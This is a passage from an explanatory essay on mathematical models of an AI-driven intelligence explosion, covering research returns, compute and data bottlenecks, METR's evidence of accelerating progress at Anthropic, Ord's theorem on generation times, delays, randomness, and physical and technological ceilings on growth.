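Tadepalli calls the left-hand sides the efficiency returns and the capability returns. As in Jones and Tonetti's intermediate case, the model can reach infinity even though AI never does every task.

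He estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research staff. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons, which doubled about every 131 days after 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. He calculates from the lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's tests that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people.

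He then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges that cover the published estimates.

| | Baseline | 95% interval | Share of draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both conditions | – | – | 49% |

Efficiency has the lower of the two returns in 80% of the draws. A laboratory might therefore automate many kinds of research and still be unable to run enough artificial researchers to keep accelerating.

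Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. His four estimates of efficiency growth range from 9% a year to more than threefold a year, which would put the efficiency returns between 0.1 and 1.4. The lowest estimate includes only improvements that help models of every size. This matters because computing power stays fixed in the loop, so improvements that help only in ever larger training runs might contribute less than they have so far.

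The capability estimate is less certain than it looks. METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, not to represent researchers' everyday work, and long projects may be much more common in real research than in METR's set. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling of the time horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work. The estimate of efficiency returns may also be too high, because the method leaves out the computing power that laboratories bought as their staff grew.

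### A fixed number of computers

The only computers in Tadepalli's model are those that run artificial researchers. Laboratories also need computers for experiments, which he describes as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

If computing power for experiments is fixed, e is 0.5 when experiments and labour are moderately good substitutes (σ = 1) and labour has a weight of one half. That value of e is too low for a blow-up with r = 1.39. If σ is below one, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing, so e falls to zero and no value of r is high enough. If σ is above one, labour can replace experiments well enough that the condition is still r > 1.

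Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024. Labour and computing power were good substitutes in one version of their model, but σ was about zero in another version that allowed for the growing size of the largest AI models.

The two versions differ in what counts as an experiment. Suppose a useful test of a new method takes a tenth of a laboratory's computers, because researchers have to try it on a model nearly as large as the best one. The laboratory can then run ten tests at a time, however many artificial researchers it has. But if small tests are informative, and better software makes each one need less computing, the number of tests rises with A, and the original condition r > 1 still applies.

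Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in much larger models, but they already extrapolate from very small ones, and further research could improve those extrapolations. With only four laboratories and two opposite results, the question seems open.

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems now learn from their own attempts, because computers can check the answers. AI research may also suit this method, since a system can often test a change and measure the result quickly. Biology would still depend on slower and more expensive experiments.

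### Putting AI labour to other uses

A company or government could also deliberately weaken the loop by moving artificial researchers from improving AI to other work, such as safety. Li and colleagues show that diverting a constant share of the labour only delays the singularity. If half always goes elsewhere, the singularity arrives after about 44 months instead of 17.

Diverting a growing share of labour away from research can prevent the singularity. Growth is exponential if the remaining research effort rises as A^(1/r). With r = 1.39, a tenfold rise in A must raise that effort 5.3-fold instead of tenfold, so 47% of the labour has to go elsewhere. The next table gives the shares for other values of r.

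| r | Share diverted when A has risen tenfold | Share diverted when A has risen a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 14% | 36% |
| 1.39 | 47% | 85% |
| 1.9 | 66% | 96% |

Diverting more than this makes growth slower than exponential. A policy that sets the share in advance would need a good estimate of r, but the estimates cover at least the whole range of the table. Companies would also have to divert more labour as that labour became more productive, which is when competition might make diverting it hardest.

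Diverting AI labour to oversight can prevent the blow-up without enabling oversight to keep up with capability. In an example from Li and colleagues, nearly all AI labour eventually goes to overseeing AI, and capability grows only exponentially. Oversight still falls further behind, because ideas for improving it get harder to find much faster than ideas for improving capability.

### How strong is the feedback now?

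Laboratories already use AI for much of their research, but that doesn't show that e is above 1/r. An assistant that doubles every researcher's output and never improves raises growth only temporarily, as the research subsidy does in Jones's model. Growth keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI continues to add enough to research effort.

Tom Cunningham and colleagues set out a framework for measuring this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Chan and colleagues cite that paper and conclude that the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

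The laboratories' own figures mostly measure how much AI is used. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI measured 3.1 working days of AI agents' running time for each human working day. None of these figures gives r or e, because a day of running time may be worth much more or much less than a day of a person's work. OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete in hours or days. Chan and colleagues also note that success on benchmarks doesn't always make people more productive.

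Stronger evidence of an acceleration came on 5 November, when METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmark scores, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion.

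METR listed several weaknesses in its own result. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result also depends on models that the public can't use. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), notes that with public models alone one can still argue for a single step up in 2026 and no lasting change in pace.

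Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes complaints that METR depends on the company's cooperation. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but thought it was hard to say exactly how much.

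Even if the twofold acceleration is real, it doesn't show that the loop meets the condition. Under the power law, the growth rate doubles halfway to the singularity, but it can also double because researchers get a better tool, without leading to a singularity.

One comparison in the report points towards weak returns. In informal polls, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If research effort had risen 12-fold while progress only doubled, λ would be about 0.3, far below Chan's 1.40. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, and employees may have overestimated the benefit. But the gap could also mean that something other than labour, such as computing power for experiments, now limits progress.

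Many forecasters nevertheless brought their dates forward. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research by the end of that year at somewhat under 50%. These forecasts are mainly about when AI will be able to do the research, and what happens afterwards still depends on r and on computing power for experiments. To estimate r better, Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and the computers that run artificial researchers.

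## Do delays, chance and physical limits remove the singularity?

Most of the equations so far assume that an improvement speeds up research immediately, that progress is smooth, and that there is always more to find. None of these assumptions is true of real research, and dropping any of them can change whether and when the model reaches infinity.

### Progress in steps

A new AI model can help with research only after its developers have finished training it. Ord compares this delay to the one in audio feedback, when a microphone picks up its own speaker. The sound has to cross the room before the microphone picks it up again, so the volume rises in steps, each lasting about a tenth of a second if the speaker is 30 metres away. Those steps are too short to hear, but a step in AI research can last for months.

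If every step takes the same time, A can't become infinite on any date. Only a finite number of steps fit in before that date, and each adds a finite amount. Making the steps larger doesn't help. Suppose that A grows by its own square at each step:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + Aₙ².

The smooth version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one unit of time if A starts at 1. The stepped version goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, then to over 3 million and over 10 trillion. The number of digits roughly doubles with each step, which is double exponential growth. But A is still finite after any number of steps.

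When the steps are short, losing the singularity makes little practical difference. The earlier hyperbola starts with 2% growth and becomes infinite in year 50. If A changes only once a year instead of continuously, it is 4.4 in year 40, when the smooth curve is at 5, and only 18 in year 50. But it passes a million in year 57 and a billion billion in year 59. The smooth equation is a good approximation while A grows by a few percent per step, but not once a single step adds 15% or more.

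### Ord's theorem

The steps can also get shorter. Ord calls the length of one turn of the feedback loop the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations and nuclear chain reactions. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth step and ΔAₙ the amount that A gains in it. His theorem states that A becomes infinite in finite time if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... is finite, and

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + ... grows without limit.

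The proof has three cases. If the step lengths have an infinite sum, only finitely many steps happen before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the gains have a finite sum, A never exceeds some fixed level. If the step lengths have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum, infinitely many steps happen before a definite date, and A passes every level by then.

The artificial engineers whose doublings take 2 years, 1 year and 6 months meet both conditions. Step lengths of 1/n do not, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. As with growth rules, a small change can decide whether the total time is finite. Step lengths of 1/(n log n) still have an infinite sum, but squaring the logarithm makes it finite.

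A large surplus on one condition can't make up for a small shortfall on the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth step takes 1/n of a month, say, and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all in about two months, but it never becomes infinite in finite time. In his other example, the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A. A becomes infinite after about 100.6 months, the total length of the steps, but a month earlier it is only about 460. For almost all of that time, A is vastly larger in the first example, which has no singularity.

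Ord concludes that singular growth depends mainly on shortening the loop, and that if the loop can't be shortened indefinitely, growth is normally superexponential without a singularity. This is correct about whether A literally reaches infinity, but the examples show that the gains per step can matter far more than shortening the loop for the size of A at a given date.

Generation time is also easy to confuse with doubling time. If A grows by its own square in steps of one month, the average doubling time is one month in the first step, then 0.63 months, 0.36, 0.18 and 0.09. It soon halves with every step, so each halving takes a month, however many doublings that month contains. In the thought experiment about engineers, the doubling time instead halves after each doubling.

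A population can double in much less time than one generation takes. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the example of fruit flies. A fruit fly takes about seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could therefore become about 200 in eight days, doubling in little more than a day on average, although a generation takes over a week.

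### A fixed delay

Li and colleagues get a similar result without steps. In their equation, improvements arrive continuously but take a time D to reach the artificial researchers:

dA/dt = c A(t)^(1−β) [k A(t − D)]^λ.

Today's knowledge determines how hard the next idea is to find, while the amount of research depends on the software that was available D months ago. Substituting B = A^β simplifies this to

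dB/dt = C B(t − D)^r,

where C is a constant. Over the next D months, the right-hand side depends only on values of B that are already in the past. These are finite, so B is finite at the end of the period, and the same argument then applies to the next period. No value of r gives a singularity.

If r is above one, growth is still faster than exponential. In the long run, each period of length D multiplies log A by r, so that

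log log A grows like t log(r)/D.

With Chan's r of 1.39 and a delay of three months, log A eventually doubles every 6.4 months. The next table starts with software efficiency growing at 15.4% a month, as before, and assumes that A was 1 until then.

| Month | A without a delay | A with a three-month delay | A with steady 15.4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 26 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| 17 | infinite | 11 | 14 |
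| 24 | – | 52 | 40 |
| 30 | – | 330 | 100 |
| 36 | – | 4,800 | 260 |

The three-month delay has a large effect here because it is two-thirds of the 4.5 months that A would take to double at its starting pace. For about the first 21 months, A stays below the steady exponential.

Li and colleagues warn that their proof holds only if all feedback from research effort passes through the delay. If current knowledge also helps directly, and strongly enough that φ is above one, A still becomes infinite however long the delay is. The population can also reach infinity in finite time in *Population dynamics with nonlinear delayed carrying capacity* (2014), where the carrying capacity responds late to population size but cooperation among people already alive speeds up growth immediately.

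### What sets the generation time?

Sergei Kapitza, whose work Sandberg cites, kept the rule that population growth depends on the square of population but accounted for the limited speed of human reproduction. This removed the singularity and turned the hyperbola into a curve that starts to level off around the year 2000.

AI research has many feedback loops of very different lengths. In Ord's examples, a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, a better way of training a model takes months, and a change to the scaffold (the ordinary software that surrounds a model and gives it tools) takes seconds. For hardware, Forethought gives months to bring a new technology into chip factories, many more months to print the chips, and years to build new factories.

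Whether these times can keep shrinking is disputed. Eth and Davidson point out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that past improvements in algorithms made experiments and training runs more efficient, so training might get faster with each generation. Forethought adds that the short loops would be automated first and the resulting progress would then shorten the long ones.

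Ord doubts that the shortest loops can do so much. An AI agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold never changes the model inside, so he expects its gains to run out quickly. Other loops can probably be shortened a great deal, but he thinks each needs some minimum time to make an improvement. This is hard to dispute, since even a perfectly designed experiment takes time to run, but it doesn't establish how long the minimum is. Ord suggests that leading AI companies might be required to report their current generation times.

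### When the date is random

Research also depends on luck. Li and colleagues studied its effect on the date with the same model of randomly timed improvements that they used for detecting an acceleration. It has no delay. If each improvement multiplies A by 1 + h, it shortens the average wait for the next by the factor

q = 1/(1 + h)^b.

If the first wait averages w, the average time to infinity is w + wq + wq² + ... = w/(1 − q). For example, if each improvement doubles A, b is 0.39 and the first wait averages 4.5 months, then q is 0.76 and the average time to infinity is 19 months. If b is zero or negative, the average wait never shrinks, and A stays finite at every date. So the threshold is still r = 1, as in the smooth equation. Li and colleagues prove that this holds even if the improvements vary in size.

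Chance does make the date of the singularity vary. The next table again uses b = 0.39 and the same starting pace, for which the smooth equation puts the singularity at 16.7 months.

| Size of each improvement | Average time to infinity (months) | Range that contains 90% of histories | Chance of infinity within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
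| 100% | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| 900% | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

The date of the singularity depends heavily on the first two or three waits when progress comes from a few large improvements, whereas the short and long waits nearly cancel out when there are many small ones. Rare breakthroughs make the average date later, but they also make a very early date more likely.

As the date approaches, the forecast becomes more precise in days, but not in proportion to the time left. After each improvement, the rest of the process is a copy of the whole with every wait shortened by the same factor, so the next wait always makes up the same share of the expected time left. That share is about a quarter when each improvement doubles A.

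At the start of that example, the expected time left is 19 months, with a 90% range of 9.7 to 31.9 months. After ten doublings, the expected time left is about 39 days, with a range of 20 to 65 days. In both cases, the range runs from roughly half to 1.7 times the expected time. Even an observer who knows every parameter exactly can't narrow it, because the remaining uncertainty comes from waits that haven't happened yet.

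Suppose a government needs twelve months to put a safeguard in place and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the singularity. According to Li and colleagues, it has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the example, the doubling time is already below that at the start, at 4.5 months.

Uncertainty about b adds a long tail of late dates. Li and colleagues calculated when the smooth equation would reach infinity, assuming r is above one, using the bell curve they had fitted to one published range for r. The median is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. The average is infinite because the time to infinity is proportional to 1/b, and b could be arbitrarily close to zero.

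Their improvements never make A smaller, whereas Roodman's model of world output allows for setbacks. Physicists have studied noise in a simpler equation, in which a quantity falls to zero on a definite date, as Roodman's X does. *Power laws and stretched exponentials in a noisy finite-time-singularity model* reports that noise replaces that date with a range of possible dates, which peaks at the original date and has a long tail of later ones. In the population model with a delayed carrying capacity, even weak noise shifts the date, and the noise matters more than the length of the delay.

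### Ceilings and S-curves

A model can also include a limit to growth directly. The usual way is to subtract a term that is tiny at first but eventually catches up with growth. For exponential growth, this gives the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K = kA(1 − A/K).

While A is far below K, the bracket is close to one and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches K, the bracket falls toward zero and A levels off. A therefore follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling at K.

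The same bracket works for a hyperbola:

dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/K).

The next table compares the two when A starts at 1, growth starts at about 2% a year and the ceiling is 1,000.

| Level of A | Year reached, exponential with a ceiling | Year reached, hyperbola with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 116 | 45.1 |
| 100 | 235 | 49.7 |
| 500 | 345 | 50.2 |
| 900 | 455 | 50.4 |
| 990 | 575 | 50.5 |

Both curves are S-shaped, but the exponential one takes 220 years to go from 100 to 900, and the hyperbolic one takes eight months. Before year 40, the hyperbolic curve stays within 1% of its counterpart without a ceiling, so data up to then would be almost useless for estimating where the ceiling is.

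A higher ceiling also allows faster growth in the hyperbolic model. The growth rate peaks halfway to the ceiling, at 500% a year in this example, and a ceiling a thousand times higher would raise that peak rate a thousandfold. Under the logistic equation, the growth rate never exceeds its starting value. Forethought likewise argues that higher limits give AI progress more time to accelerate.

The idea production function alone never puts a ceiling on knowledge. With constant research effort, even a strongly negative φ slows the growth of A but never stops it. Ord regards this as a by-product of the power law, not as evidence that discovery can continue forever. There might be only a finite number of useful facts about nature. Sandberg notes that this would fit a logistic equation, in which new facts get harder to find as fewer remain.

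How growth ends can depend on which limit takes effect first. Sandberg describes a model by Rein Taagepera in which population and technology grow together while people use up nonrenewable resources. Growth starts hyperbolic. If resources run short, population levels off and probably declines. If people learn to recycle in time, hyperbolic growth continues until something else stops it. If the population becomes very large while resources are still plentiful, growth becomes double exponential, because additional people eventually stop speeding up technology.

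### Bounds from physics

Physics sets some limits that no technology can get around, but they are very high. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information fits into a region of a given size and energy. For a system of one kilogram and one metre, Sandberg puts it at about 10^43 bits, which is 143 doublings from a single bit. A process that doubled its stored information once a year would reach the bound in 143 years, and one whose doubling time halved with each doubling would reach it before its singularity.

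The speed of light limits expansion. A civilisation that spreads in all directions for a time t can reach a volume of at most

(4/3)πc³t³,

where c is the speed of light. This volume grows at a rate of 3/t. After 150 years of expansion, that is 2% a year, and after 1,000 years only 0.3%. Any quantity that needs a fixed amount of space or matter per unit must therefore eventually grow more slowly than an exponential.

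Physical limits may not cap knowledge, because people can improve a theory without using more matter. Sandberg thinks an upper limit is less obvious for knowledge, culture or value than for physical quantities. The information bound rules out infinite storage, but it doesn't limit how useful the stored information can be.

Ord lists several lower ceilings that AI might reach much sooner. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of what another design could do with the same computing power. Training data may lack information about whole areas of life, especially knowledge that people never put into words. Even perfect reasoning has limits, since some questions need experiments and some systems are too chaotic to predict.

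### A fast exponential

A floor on the generation time has a different effect from a ceiling on A. Suppose each turn of the loop improves A by 10%, the first turn takes 90 days, and each later turn takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a floor, infinitely many turns fit into 900 days, and A becomes infinite at the end of that time.

If no turn can take less than a week, A has risen about 25-fold by day 900 and doubles every 51 days from then on. If the minimum is one day, A has risen about 140-fold and doubles every week. In both cases, growth is exponential again, but much faster than at the start, when A was doubling about every 21 months. Growth is exponential because each turn adds the same percentage. If each turn added a fixed amount instead, A would approach linear growth.

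Ord combines a floor on generation time with a ceiling on A, which gives four phases. At first, people do the research and A grows exponentially. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs, so growth is superexponential. When the generation time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again, but faster than at first. Finally, A nears its ceiling and levels off. The accelerating equations may describe the second phase well, but no single curve of that kind fits all of it, because the growth rate rises more and more slowly towards the end of the phase.

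Ord finds this sequence quite plausible, though it requires the floor to take effect before the ceiling. If the ceiling took effect first, the fast exponential would be short or missing.

### How much growth is possible before the limits?

Forethought has roughly estimated how much further AI can grow, measured in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. Effective compute has recently risen about tenfold a year.

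| Source of growth | Possible increase | Years at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10^12 | 12 |
| Chip technology | 10^6, of which 10^2 with today's kind of chip | 6 |
| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | 10^5 | 5 |
| Chip production, using all of the sun's energy | a further 10^9 | 9 |

The software figure has two parts. Forethought supposes that the first AI systems to match top human experts will need about 10^29 operations of training, compared with about 10^24 for a person's learning, which leaves room for a 10^5-fold improvement. The other factor of 10^7 is for learning more efficiently than the human brain does, and there is little evidence for its size. Davidson and Houlden's study, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, allows for anything from 10^6 to 10^16. In a comment on the study, Davidson said he had interviewed people and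 asked them to guess the size of possible gains beyond the brain's efficiency. He agreed that the real uncertainty is much wider than the modelled range.

Forethought also estimates that the fastest conceivable pace is about one doubling of effective compute a day, roughly 100 times the recent rate. It bases this estimate partly on the fruit flies and partly on improvements to finished AI models that developers could add and test within a day. It notes that regulation or technical problems could keep the actual pace well below this theoretical limit.

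Without such a limit, the software loop with r = 1.39 reaches infinity after 17 months. We can calculate the limit's effect by assuming that A follows the smooth equation until its doubling time falls to a fixed minimum, and then grows exponentially.

| Shortest possible doubling time | A when acceleration stops | Month when it stops | Month when A reaches 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one month | 47 | 13 | 47 |
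| one week | 2,000 | 16 | 22 |
| one day | 300,000 | 17 | 17 |

Without a limit on speed, A would pass 10^12 only about fifteen minutes before the singularity. In this calculation, the limit on speed therefore always takes effect before A reaches the estimated ceiling on software. A limit of one day delays reaching that ceiling by less than three weeks, and a limit of one month by two and a half years.

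These figures are based on r staying at 1.39 up to the ceiling. That is optimistic, because the returns to research would probably fall as fewer improvements remained. Forethought also considers a case in which software progress speeds up sharply but slows after only a thousandfold gain, and the next acceleration has to wait for new chips and factories. Ord points out that an explosion could stall even earlier because of a weakness in the AI systems that started it, so two explosions with different starting points might end at very different levels.
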